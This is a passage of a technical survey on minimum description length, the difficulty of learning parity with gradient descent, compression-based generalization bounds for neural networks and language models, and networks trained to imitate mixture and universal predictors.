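The rivals of parity show where the exponential comes from. Suppose parity is correct and the learner has seen the labels of all strings up to length n. Rival n fits all these labels, but the learner will get the next one wrong if it picks that rival. A description of rival n has to include n, so only finitely many rivals can be described with a fixed number of extra bits. A shortfall of C bits allows at most C/λ extra bits of description, enough for roughly 2^(C/λ) rivals. Each can cause one error before a label rules it out.

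When the penalty λ is below 1, a hypothesis that memorises the data can get a lower score than the correct one. For example, with λ = 0.9 and 1,000 flips of a fair coin, the fair-coin hypothesis is short, but encoding the flips with it takes 1,000 bits. A hypothesis that stores all the flips takes a little over 1,000 bits to describe, which count as a little over 900 in the score, and leaves nothing to encode. It therefore scores lower, and its advantage grows with every flip, but its next prediction is arbitrary. Li and colleagues construct a learner that stays within a fixed number of bits of the lowest score but forecasts every flip with certainty, for a squared error of 1/2 at each step. A low score allows this failure but doesn't guarantee it, since a hypothesis that stored the flips and then predicted a fair coin would score about the same.

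A shortfall proportional to the length of the shortest message fails for a different reason, and no penalty fixes it. When the data are random, the shortest message gets longer as data arrive, so a fixed percentage of it is a growing number of bits. On a fair coin, the hypothesis "heads with probability 55%" takes about 1.007 bits per flip instead of 1. A learner that accepts anything within 1% of the best score can keep that hypothesis forever, and its total error grows without limit. Li and colleagues prove the same for every percentage above zero, using a coin with a small enough bias.

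A 1% tolerance can lead to worse errors than a slightly wrong probability. Suppose random errors flip a tenth of parity's labels, and the learner has seen every string up to length 20. The shortest message is about 984,000 bits long, so the tolerance allows about 9,800 extra bits. The rival rule's message is only 112 bits longer than parity's, so the rule is acceptable. It remains so for about 3,800 further labels, even though it contradicts most of them. The learner could also choose, at every step, a rule that follows parity up to the present and reverses it from the next string on. Stating the switching point takes a few dozen bits, far fewer than the tolerance allows. An optimiser could therefore stay within 1% of the best score and still make a bad forecast every time.

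Without noise, the shortest message for parity's labels never exceeds 136 bits. A 1% shortfall is therefore less than 2 bits, so the guarantee for a fixed shortfall applies to the same optimiser.

Engineers usually measure loss as an average per example. If a network's average loss stays a fixed amount above the lowest possible, its total excess loss grows in proportion to the data, and the theorems give no guarantee in that case. The failures that can result are worst cases, and nobody has shown that gradient training picks hypotheses that fail this way. But a low average loss doesn't rule them out, so any guarantee for trained networks has to come from knowing which of the many nearly best hypotheses training tends to find.

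### An objective with the right minimum

Training could also minimise a different quantity. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) proves that some measures of a transformer's description length reward every computable regularity. The proof uses a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights.

1. A row of adjustable tokens in front of the input holds a program, and the remaining weights form an interpreter that runs it.
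2. The code for the weights charges one bit for each bit of the program, plus a constant for the interpreter.

The lowest total length is then within a constant of the length of the best two-part code whose programs fit the transformer's time and memory limits. Those limits disappear as the number of layers and tokens grows.

That code gives no probability to weights outside the construction, so gradient training can't use it. Shaw and colleagues designed a smoother version, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. Each weight contributes to the training objective the divergence of its distribution from a prior that many weights share. A weight that the network doesn't use can keep the prior as its distribution and contribute nothing. The prior is a mixture of bell curves that training also adjusts, so weights that cluster around a few values contribute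 little. Shaw and colleagues proved that the minimum of this objective has the same guarantee in the limit.

The proof concerns the minimum, and the experiment tested whether training reaches it. The task was parity, with 100,000 training strings of up to 20 symbols and test strings of 21 to 40 symbols. Shaw and colleagues used the compiler to build a correct network by hand in the same architecture. All three networks in the table labelled every training string correctly.

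| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | ordinary loss | not applicable | 25 | 56.4% |
| random | description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| built by hand | description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The objective clearly ranks the right network first, since the code for the hand-built weights is over 3,000 times shorter than the code that training found. Training from random weights did not even compress the data usefully, because the trained network's code is 28 times as long as the 100,000 bits needed to list the 100,000 training labels. With a shortfall this large, it doesn't matter whether the tolerance is fixed or proportional.

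Shaw and colleagues had used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Switching to plain stochastic gradient descent did not help, as it fitted the training labels badly and scored 49.6% on the longer strings. On a much smaller task, copying four bits, the best code found from random weights was 337 bits long, and a hand-set one was 99 bits. The learned prior had collapsed into one broad bump, while the hand-set prior had several narrow peaks. This difference suggests a specific fault that better training might correct, and Shaw and colleagues tried only a few ways of setting the initial distributions.

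### Keeping a correct network and finding one

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started with correct networks, so training did not have to discover them, and asked which objectives would leave them unchanged. The six tasks were small formal languages, including strings of a's followed by equally many b's, balanced brackets, and a fragment of English with one noun. For each language they had a small recurrent network (one that reads a string symbol by symbol and carries information forward) whose predictions matched the true probabilities.

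Their description length counts the bits needed to write down the network's structure and its weights as fractions. The weight 1/10 takes few bits, while the smaller weight 0.02234 takes many because it equals 1,117/50,000. They compared this measure with L1 and L2, two standard penalties on the size of the weights, and with no penalty on the weights. The length of a fraction doesn't change smoothly with its value, so gradient training can't minimise the description length. They instead used a genetic search, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones.

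When the search could change both structure and weights, the networks chosen by description length had test losses within 2% of the theoretical optimum on all six languages. The worst results were 16% above the optimum with an L1 penalty, 21% with L2 and 39% with no penalty. The MDL networks were also much smaller. For the English fragment, the search cut the description from 870 bits to 414.

Two results from Abudy and colleagues don't fit their conclusion that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations. For strings with two types of bracket, the search replaced a perfect network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits whose test loss was 2% worse. This was the correct choice under MDL, because the total message on the training data fell from about 2,701 bits to 2,457. For the English fragment, the selected network gave probability zero to a correct next word. These results are compatible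 with the convergence theorems, which allow a wrong but shorter hypothesis to be selected until more data arrive.

The gradient descent experiments covered three of the languages and the three objectives other than MDL. Test loss rose in every case. Without a penalty, it rose by at most about 0.2 percentage points relative to the optimum, compared with up to 4.2 points under L1 or L2. So the weight penalties, which Abudy and colleagues tried at only one strength, caused most of the drift away from correct networks.

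Genetic search under MDL has also found some correct networks. It produced the one for balanced brackets, and some of the same researchers had used it to find others in earlier work. But these networks are tiny, with descriptions of a few hundred bits, and each search in the new study ran on 252 processor cores for up to two days. In both studies, gradient training from random weights failed to find a rule that held for longer strings.

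### Why gradients carry so little information about parity

For some rules, gradient training can't even fit the data in a reasonable time. The standard example is parity on a hidden subset of the input. Each input has d random bits, and the label is whether the number of 1s in the subset is odd or even. The learner has to find which positions are in the subset.

Linear algebra solves this quickly. Write vᵢ = 1 if position i counts and 0 if it doesn't. Each example is then an equation in which only odd and even matter. With three positions, suppose the input 110 has label 1 (odd), 011 has label 1, and 111 has label 0. The equations are

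v₁ + v₂ = 1, v₂ + v₃ = 1, v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives v₃ = 1, because −1 and 1 are both odd. Then v₂ = 0 and v₁ = 1, so positions 1 and 3 count. For 50 bits there are 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, but 60 random examples determine the right one with probability above 99.9%, and a computer solves the equations almost instantly.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah showed that the gradient of the expected loss is nearly the same whichever subset is correct. Their argument uses squared error, where p(x) is the network's output and h(x) is the correct label, written as +1 or −1.

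1. The gradient is the average of (p(x) − h(x))∇p(x) over all inputs. Only the part with h(x)∇p(x) depends on the hidden subset, and it measures how strongly the labels correlate with the network's sensitivity to its weights.
2. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. In geometric terms, they are perpendicular directions.
3. A fixed quantity can't point strongly in many perpendicular directions at once. If G² is the average squared size of ∇p(x), the squared correlations with all 2ᵈ parities add up to at most G².
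4. On average over the possible subsets, the squared signal is therefore at most G²/2ᵈ.

For 50 bits this is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ G², so the part of the gradient that depends on the answer has a typical size of at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ G. Random examples give a noisy estimate of the expected gradient, and averaging enough of them to make the noise as small as this signal would take about 10¹⁵ examples. The bound holds for every architecture, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't help unless it makes G enormous. In an experiment with a one-hidden-layer network, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw no progress beyond guessing once d reached about 30.

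The theorem averages over subsets, so it doesn't show that any particular parity, such as parity of the whole string, is hard to learn. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, closed this gap for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, starting weights drawn from a normal distribution, and gradient descent with a little random noise at each step. For any fixed parity on enough bits, they proved that the loss stays exponentially close to its value for a useless network unless the number of steps is exponentially large. With 1,000 hidden units, a million steps and noise of variance 1, their theorem begins to apply to full parity only at about 2,200 bits, so it doesn't explain the difficulty at 30 bits. It also uses a simplified loss that rewards correlation with the labels.

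Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, studied the shape of the loss for tree tensor networks, simplified models that multiply their inputs together along the branches of a tree and can compute parity exactly. If the problem is realizable, the loss has no valleys that trap training above its lowest value. However, near a half-learned parity on n bits, there is a point from which every downward path starts out extremely flat. The loss falls no faster than the distance moved raised to a power of at least n/2, so with 50 bits a move of 0.1 lowers it by roughly 10⁻²⁵. Furman and colleagues don't prove that training reaches such points.

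None of this explains the result of Shaw and colleagues, whose networks labelled every training string correctly. Their data included short strings, on which parity is easy to detect, but the networks learned a rule that failed on longer strings. A network can therefore miss the correct rule either because the gradient hardly points towards it or because training first reaches another rule that fits the data.

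### Networks built to imitate a learning algorithm

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parity, with almost the same accuracy. "Efficient" means that the time and the number of examples grow no faster than a power of the input size. The network's size and training time also stay within a limit of this kind.

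The proof builds a network whose starting weights encode a general-purpose computer. Training on an example changes some weights so that they store information about it, and these changes also carry out the steps of the chosen learning algorithm. For parity, the algorithm can be the linear algebra above, so the builder doesn't need to know which positions determine the parity. A single starting network can work for all problems that are learnable within a given limit on time and data.

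Their construction uses one example per step. Averaging over all possible inputs removes the information about individual examples. Abbe and Sandon proved that, for large n, gradient descent on such averages needs at least 2^(n/10) steps to do noticeably better than guessing on random parities if each step contains even an exponentially small amount of noise.

In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) found that what gradient training can learn depends on the precision of the gradient relative to the batch size. One example changes the average over b examples by only about 1/b, so the rounding must be fine enough to preserve that change. Their construction works if gradients lie between −1 and 1 and the rounding error is below 1/(8b). A batch of 128 examples needs an error below 1/1,024, or about 10 bits of precision. Even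 training on the same 100,000 examples at every step needs only about 20 bits. With much coarser rounding, gradient training on large batches can learn less.

So precision isn't a serious obstacle, but the result does require special starting weights. Shoshani and Shamir call the necessary architecture and initialisation "sufficiently contrived". Crediting gradient descent with the success would be misleading, because whoever set the weights had already chosen a learning algorithm and its inductive bias. Still, the theorem refutes any blanket claim that gradient methods can't find the right hypothesis. A negative result has to specify the starting weights, the batch size and the precision, as the theorems on parity do.

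### Which results depend on unproved assumptions

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. Lance Fortnow described the result that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Many results about the hardness of other problems relied on the hypothesis, but the results on gradient training do not.

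| Source | Hardness result | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | The expected gradient carries almost no information about a random parity | none |
| Shoshani and Shamir | Noisy gradient descent fails on any fixed, long parity with one hidden layer | none |
| Abbe and Sandon | Noisy gradient descent on full averages fails on random parities | none |
| Abbe and colleagues, citing earlier work | No efficient method always finds the weights with the fewest training errors | P ≠ NP |
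| Abbe and colleagues, citing earlier work | No efficient learner can learn every efficiently computable rule | one-way functions exist |

The first three results follow from the fact that different parities are uncorrelated, or from the behaviour of random weights and noise. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT wouldn't affect them, just as the speed of linear algebra doesn't. Furman and colleagues rely on a 1998 theorem by Kearns about learners that see only approximate averages over the data. That theorem is also unconditional, as are the failures of approximate MDL.

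The last two rows were always conditional. P ≠ NP means that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no efficient algorithm, and one-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied P ≠ NP, but its failure doesn't imply P = NP, and that question remains open. The failure does remove a reason to think that the worst cases of training take exponential time. They may take much less time and still have no efficient algorithm.

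The fourth result holds even for a network with two hidden units and labels that such a network could fit exactly. Overparameterised networks are usually much easier to fit, but Abbe and colleagues point out that most weight settings with zero training error would generalise very poorly.

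## What happens when networks fit noisy data exactly?

The random-label experiment mentioned in the first section comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). They trained a network with 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. With the true labels, the network fitted every training image and labelled 86% of new images correctly. When trained with the same settings on random labels, it again fitted every training image but labelled only 9.8% of new images correctly, about the same as guessing. When they randomised only some of the labels, the network still fitted them all, and its error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels.

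Several older guarantees can't explain why the network did well on the true labels. Two of them depend on how flexible the hypothesis class is. One uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The other uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the best hypothesis in the class can match random labels. If a network can match random labels perfectly, its Rademacher complexity is close to the maximum of 1, and the guarantee allows any test error. A third guarantee uses uniform stability, which measures how much the trained network can change when one training example changes. This measure doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish the run that generalised from the run that didn't.

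Engineers also discourage overfitting with techniques such as weight decay and training on randomly cropped images. In this experiment, these techniques raised accuracy on new images from 86% to 89%, so most of that accuracy needs another explanation.

The experiment does not rule out guarantees that depend on the particular hypothesis a network learns, such as those based on the hypothesis's code length. Noise is a problem for these guarantees too.

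### Why MDL can stay wrong forever

*Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004) proves that MDL can keep choosing bad classifiers however much data it gets, even when a much better one is among its candidates. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) gives a simpler construction.

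Each example has a label, chosen by a fair coin flip, and an infinite sequence of bits. The first bit matches the label 90% of the time. Each later bit matches it 75% of the time, independently of the other bits. Each rule on the learner's list predicts that the label equals the bit at one particular position. The rule for the first bit takes about 3 bits to describe, and the rule for bit k takes a little over log₂ k.

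Suppose the learner has seen 1,000 examples. The first rule gets about 100 of them wrong, and stating which ones takes about 469 bits. Each other rule fits all 1,000 labels with probability 0.75¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁴¹⁵. Because the row of rules is endless, one of the first 2⁴¹⁵ or so probably does fit them all. Describing that rule takes about 415 bits plus a small overhead, with no errors to state. MDL therefore selects it, although it will be wrong on 25% of new examples.

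More data will soon contradict this lucky rule, but another one further along the row will replace it. Both code lengths grow in proportion to the number of examples, so the lucky rules keep their advantage. The learner's error stays at 25%, even though a rule with 10% error is available.

In Grünwald and Langford's construction, the best rule is wrong 20% of the time and MDL's error can come arbitrarily close to 36%. They proved that a mixture predictor can fail in the same way. Its log loss is still at most log₂(1/w) bits above that of any hypothesis on the list, but this guarantee only weakly limits mistakes when labels are noisy. If the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, the guarantee permits the mixture a log loss of about 0.469 bits per label. Each mistake adds at least 1 bit, so the mixture could be wrong on up to 46.9% of the labels without violating the guarantee.

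These problems are not realizable once we treat each rule as a probabilistic hypothesis. "The label equals the first bit, with a 10% chance of error" is not the true source, because the other bits also carry information about the label. A majority vote among many of the bits would almost always be right, but the list contains no such rule. Grünwald and Langford note that the failure can occur even when no rule of any kind beats the best one on the list. That best rule need only make all its errors on a group of hard examples, while under the hypothesis errors are equally likely everywhere.

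They argue that this matters in practice because people often use Bayesian classifiers without knowing how the noise arises. They leave open whether the result extends naturally to classifiers with real-valued outputs, such as neural networks, because their rules give only yes-or-no answers. The result also depends on the code, since the possible gap shrinks if the description length grows faster than log₂ k.

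### The shortest program that fits every noisy label

Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, studied an interpolating learner, which returns the shortest program that fits every label. They assumed independent examples whose inputs are long and varied enough that the same input never appears with two different labels. If random errors flip a share L of the labels of some computable rule, they proved that the learner's error on new noisy labels tends to

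2L(1 − L).

With 10% noise, this is 18%.

Suppose the rule is parity. A program could fit the labels exactly by computing parity and storing a list of exceptions. New strings would almost never be on the list, so the error on new labels would stay at about 10%. But the program would have to identify each string on the list, which takes many bits if the strings are long.

The labels can be fitted exactly with fewer bits. A function that flips parity's answer on a random tenth of all strings has about a 2^(−0.469m) chance of matching the errors in m training labels. Among slightly more than 2^(0.469m) such functions, one probably matches them all, and its index takes about 0.469m bits to state. The program need not identify any string. However, the function also flips parity's answer on a tenth of new strings, independently of the noise in their labels. The prediction disagrees with a new label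 when exactly one of them is flipped, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The program is also wrong about parity itself on 10% of new strings, however much data it has seen.

Manoj and Srebro show that the shortest program must behave like this. Recording the noise takes 0.469m bits, and the shortest program is hardly longer than that. If it departed from parity much less often on new strings than on training strings, its departures would help identify which strings were in the training set. The program would then contain that information as well as the noise, and it is too short to hold both.

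Researchers call overfitting benign if the error still tends to the best possible value, tempered if it settles between that value and chance, and catastrophic if it is no better than chance. Choosing the shortest program that fits the data leads to tempered overfitting. When label errors depend on the input in complicated ways, Manoj and Srebro prove only that the limiting error is at most 27.8% at 10% noise, and they don't know whether it can exceed 18%.

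Their proof relies on a program that searches an enormous set of functions, so it doesn't cover small networks or programs that must run quickly. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves tempered overfitting for networks that fit noisy labels exactly and are either the smallest that do so or have randomly drawn weights. Its construction uses some weights to copy the correct rule and others to memorise the flipped labels. The steady rise in error that Zhang and colleagues observed also looks tempered, but neither theorem covers gradient-based training.

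### The worst error at each penalty

MDL with the complexity penalty λ from the previous section falls between these cases. Its score is λ times the number of bits that describe the rule, plus the number of bits that state which labels the rule gets wrong. Zhu and Srebro worked out this learner's worst-case limiting error, over all sources and codes, when the best rule has error L and a fixed code length.

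Let H(L) be the number of bits per label needed to state errors that occur at rate L, so H(0.1) is 0.469. For λ up to 1, the worst limiting error is

1 − 2^(−H(L)/λ).

For λ above 1, their formula is equivalent to finding the q below 1/2 for which

(qᵃ + (1 − q)ᵃ)^(λ−1) = 2^(−H(L)), where a = λ/(λ − 1).

With λ = 2 and 10% noise, a is also 2, and the equation becomes q² + (1 − q)² = 0.7225. Its solution is q = 0.166, so the error can end up at 16.6%.

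| Penalty λ | Worst limiting error at 10% noise |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 47.8% |
| 1 | 27.8% |
| 2 | 16.6% |
| 10 | 11.0% |

With a penalty of 0, the learner fits every label exactly. With the worst code, it can be wrong on every new example, but with program length as the code, its error rate under random noise reaches 18%. This is because a programming language can describe pseudo-random corrections to a good rule almost as briefly as possible, while an arbitrary code may have no short description of them.

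No fixed penalty on the length of a rule's description guarantees the best error of 10%. A penalty that grows slowly enough with the number of examples, m, does. Zhu and Srebro recommend growth in proportion to √m, so with 10,000 examples each bit of the description might count 100 times. If the penalty grows in proportion to m, the learner may ignore the data and keep a bad rule because its description is short.

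### Why a penalty of 1 is safe only when the source is on the list

In realizable sequence prediction, a penalty of 1 is enough to control lucky hypotheses. Let P be the true source and Q any other hypothesis. Over data x from P, the ratio Q(x)/P(x) averages at most 1, because weighting each ratio by P(x) cancels the denominator and the remaining values Q(x) add up to at most 1. So if P has prior weight w, the chance that some hypothesis on the list has a message at least k bits shorter than P's is at most 2⁻ᵏ/w, regardless of the stream's length.

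In the example with rows of bits, the best hypothesis is not the true source, and the argument fails. Let Q be the rule "the label always equals bit 50". On one example, Q assigns the label probability 1 three quarters of the time and probability 0 otherwise. The best hypothesis assigns it 0.9 nine times in ten and 0.1 once in ten, so the reciprocal of that probability averages 0.9/0.9 + 0.1/0.1 = 2. The ratio of Q's probability to the best hypothesis's therefore averages 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 on one example, and 1.5ᵐ on m examples. Rules that fit by luck gain an advantage that grows with the data, and a penalty of one bit per bit of description no longer cancels it.

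If purely random errors flip a tenth of parity's labels, the true source is "parity, with a 10% chance of error". A penalty of 1 then leads to the lowest possible error in the limit. Zhu and Srebro point out that even then, no fixed number of examples is enough for every source and code.

### What a short code still guarantees

A weaker guarantee holds even if the correct rule is not on the list. It limits the gap between a hypothesis's error on the training examples and its error on new examples from the same source. The examples must be independent, and someone must choose the code before seeing them.

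1. Take one hypothesis with a code of C bits. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, the chance that its error on m examples is more than t below its true error is at most e^(−2mt²).
2. Choose t so that this chance equals δ × 2^(−C). This gives t = √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).
3. By the Kraft inequality, the values 2^(−C) for all hypotheses add up to at most 1. The chance that any hypothesis breaks its limit is therefore at most δ.

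With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis then satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

For a hypothesis of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 1%, the last term is 0.059. If the training error is 2%, the true error is at most 7.9%.

A learner that minimises this bound avoids the trap in the example with rows of bits. After 1,000 examples, the first rule's bound is about 10% + 6% = 16%. The lucky rule makes no training errors, but its 415 bits raise its bound to about 38%. Grünwald and Langford prove that such a learner's error always tends to the lowest error of any rule on the list.

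The bound also distinguishes the two networks that Zhang and colleagues trained. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes take about 166,000 bits to record, so any network that fits them needs a code about that long. The last term is then above 1, so the bound allows any error. A network trained on the true labels might have a much shorter code, but it takes 53 million bits when stored at 32 bits per weight. The bound guarantees that the two errors differ by less than 50 percentage points only if someone compresses the network to about 36,000 bits.

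Like the guarantee for finite classes in the first section, this one limits how often the hypothesis errs but doesn't show that it is correct. Suppose a learner has 100,000 strings of at most 20 symbols, labelled by parity. The parity rule is 136 bits long and the rival rule is 248, and neither makes a training error. With δ = 1%, the bound on true error is then 2.2% for parity and 3.0% for the rival. A later section covers kinds of input that the source never produces.

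### Bounds for language models

The main difficulty in applying the bound to a large network is finding a short enough code. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first bounds that guarantee a language model does better than guessing. They treated each document as one independent example. The proof requires a loss with an upper limit, which log loss lacks, so they mixed a little of the uniform distribution over tokens into every prediction.

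To get a short code, they started the network's weights at random values that anyone can regenerate from a known seed, and let training move them only along a limited number of directions. The code then records only the movements, rounded to a few levels. The table gives results in bits per token for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights.

| Predictor | Guaranteed loss at most | Measured loss on new documents |
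|---|---|---|
| compressed network | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| ordinary network | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The compressed network's guarantee is real but weak. It also limits the error in predicting the next token to 96.4%, compared with 99.99% for guessing. The ordinary network performs far better, but its bound is far worse than guessing. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the compressed network often writes ungrammatical text. Bounds for larger models, with up to 849 million weights, were slightly better, between 11.95 and 12.10 bits.

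*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens instead of documents as data points. This makes the sample much larger, so models need less extreme compression for the bounds to be better than guessing, and the paper obtains such bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) finds that the bounds improve as models grow if the amount of data grows with them. The number of weights per training token then stays roughly constant, while the loss varies less between tokens and rounding the weights does less damage.

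*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent bounds for models with a billion or more weights. Its code describes how to retrain a network instead of listing the network's weights. One network, the teacher, learns from real data, and the code is for a second network, the student.

1. The student generates many candidate batches of text from its own predictions, using a shared random seed.
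2. The teacher picks one candidate, by a method that makes the chosen batch a random sample from the teacher's distribution.
3. The code records only the number of the chosen candidate, and the student trains on that batch.

Anyone with the seed and the recorded numbers can repeat the process and rebuild the student. Recording a choice takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions. If the predictions are the same, the first candidate will do and the choice takes almost no bits. A divergence of 20 bits would mean searching about a million candidates, so the researchers calculate the code's length without producing the code.

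The resulting codes take about one bit per weight when the amount of data suits the size of the model. The bounds are tighter than those from rounding weights to 4 bits, even assuming that rounding does not hurt performance. Qiu and colleagues also found that, among models with the same loss, larger ones had shorter codes. The guarantee applies to the student, whose loss on real data stays close to the teacher's. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives compression-based guarantees for language models used as judges.

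Testing a network on examples kept out of training gives a more precise estimate of its error than compression bounds do, and it doesn't require encoding the network. With 10,000 such examples, the true error rate is at most about 1.5 percentage points above the measured rate, with 99% probability (δ = 1%). Compression bounds are still of interest because they might explain why large networks generalise.

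### Do these bounds explain overparameterised networks?

Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* replies directly to Zhang and colleagues, arguing that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". The generalization bound depends on the code length of the hypothesis that training finds, not on how many others the network could express. The training method need not use the code. If the code gives the trained network a long description, the bound is loose but still true.

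Wilson also shows that fitting noise isn't unique to neural networks. A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that increases with the power of x, follows simple data closely and can pass through every point of pure noise. A Gaussian process reproduces the results for CIFAR-10 with partly random labels.

This is a good answer to the worry that a network with more weights than examples can't have a guarantee, but it doesn't explain why gradient training finds networks with short codes. Ebtekar and colleagues add that a preference for some hypotheses over others prevents overfitting only if it suits the problem. If every rule that fits well has a long code, the bound is useless. Restricting the learner to a small class keeps the gap between training and test error small, but the training error may be high.

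The bound is also weak for networks that have fitted noisy labels, not just for those that could. With two classes and 10% random noise, an exact fit takes at least about 0.469 bits per label on average, so the square-root term never falls below about 0.40, however many examples there are. But parity with a stored list of exceptions fits the same labels and is wrong on only about 10% of new ones. If a network's overfitting were benign in this sense, we couldn't tell from its code length.

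### Loss accumulated during training

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's complexity from its training history. They divide the training data into blocks and record the network's loss on each block before training on it. The prequential regret is the sum of these losses minus the final network's loss on all the training labels.

The three-hypothesis mixture predictor from an earlier section shows why this might measure code length. It lost just under 2 bits more than parity did, and parity's prior weight of 1/4 corresponds to a code length of 2 bits.

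Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 with different depths, batch sizes and other settings. The gap between training and test error had a correlation of 0.92 with the regret, but only 0.08 with an estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training data. The correlation between regret and the gap was also above 0.9 across 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100. Three networks that barely fitted their training data had a negative regret, which can't be a code length because code lengths are never negative.

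Yang and colleagues also prove that the expected regret is at least the expected description length of the trained weights, under an assumption that they can't check directly. They use this to derive a limit on test error, but the limit allows every test answer to be wrong. The proof includes the description length needed to state which m of the m + n examples were used for training and which n for testing. If the network is right on every training example and wrong on every test example, a random division produces that split with probability 1/N, where N is the number of possible divisions. The theorem excludes only outcomes whose probability is below a threshold smaller than 1/N, so it doesn't exclude this one.

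The correlation is therefore the main finding. Qiu and colleagues describe the same subtraction as a non-rigorous estimate of a network's size, because nobody can rebuild the network from that many bits. A simpler reason to expect a correlation is that each block consists of examples the network has not yet trained on, so its loss on them is already a kind of test result. Subtracting the training loss gives roughly the gap between test and training performance, averaged over training. The blocks and the test images also come from the same collection of photographs, so low regret is not evidence of how the network would perform on other kinds of images.

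## Do networks trained on many tasks inherit Solomonoff's bound?

The mixture theorems don't directly apply to a network trained on a single task, because it has no stated prior. They may be more relevant to a network trained on sequences from many sources, because whoever assembles the data decides how often each source appears. According to one argument, these frequencies become the network's prior weights, and the network learns to predict as a mixture would. If the sources were random programs, the network might then inherit Solomonoff's bound, which limits the total error on any source in proportion to the length of its shortest program.

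### Why a mixture has the lowest average loss

Suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, and half from one that lands heads 25% of the time. The sequences are not labeled by coin. The best forecast for the first flip is a 50% chance of heads. After one head, the first coin is three times as likely as the second, so the best forecast is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. After two heads, it is 70%. A mixture predictor that gives each coin a prior weight of 1/2 makes exactly these forecasts.

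Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, review the general argument. If source i supplies a share wᵢ of the sequences, the training data as a whole follow the mixture ξ with those weights. The average log loss of any predictor ρ is then

average loss of ρ = average loss of ξ + D(ξ‖ρ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. D is never negative, and it is zero only if ρ and ξ give every sequence the same probability. So a network that reaches the lowest possible loss must forecast as the mixture does.

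The network's weights stay fixed after training, but its forecasts adapt to each new sequence because the earlier symbols are part of its input, which researchers call in-context learning. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which networks trained on coin flips matched the exact mixture, with internal states that corresponded to the mixture's counts of heads and tails. In a harder test, where the coin's bias changed at unannounced times, the networks' total loss over 256 flips came within about 0.01 bits of the exact mixture's. The networks also acquired the mixture's prior, so those trained on one pattern of changes did worse on another, as the exact mixture does.

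The argument assumes that some setting of the weights computes the mixture and that training finds it. Large language models appear to fall short of this ideal. A mixture's current forecast for a coin must equal the average of its possible forecasts after the next flip, weighted by their probabilities. In the example above, the forecast after one head is 62.5%. The next flip will either raise it to 70%, with probability 62.5%, or lower it to 50%, and the weighted average is again 62.5%. Genewein and colleagues cite work by Falck and colleagues, who found that leading language models systematically violate this condition.

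### Training on the outputs of random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated data with programs instead of coins. Solomonoff's forecasts are incomputable, but it is easy to sample from the prior by running random programs and recording what they print. Since some programs run forever, the researchers stopped each one after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. Most random programs print dull sequences, so the researchers also sampled from a distribution that made interesting programs 137 times as common. They proved that such a change leaves the untruncated prior universal under mild conditions, including that every program keeps a positive probability.

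They trained transformers and four kinds of recurrent network, two of them with external memory. They trained each architecture at three sizes and on three kinds of data, using 64 million sequences per run.

| Training data | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Markov sources, where the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits | the exact mixture | the largest transformer matched it and the largest LSTM (a recurrent network) came close |
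| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings | the other networks | the largest transformer did best |
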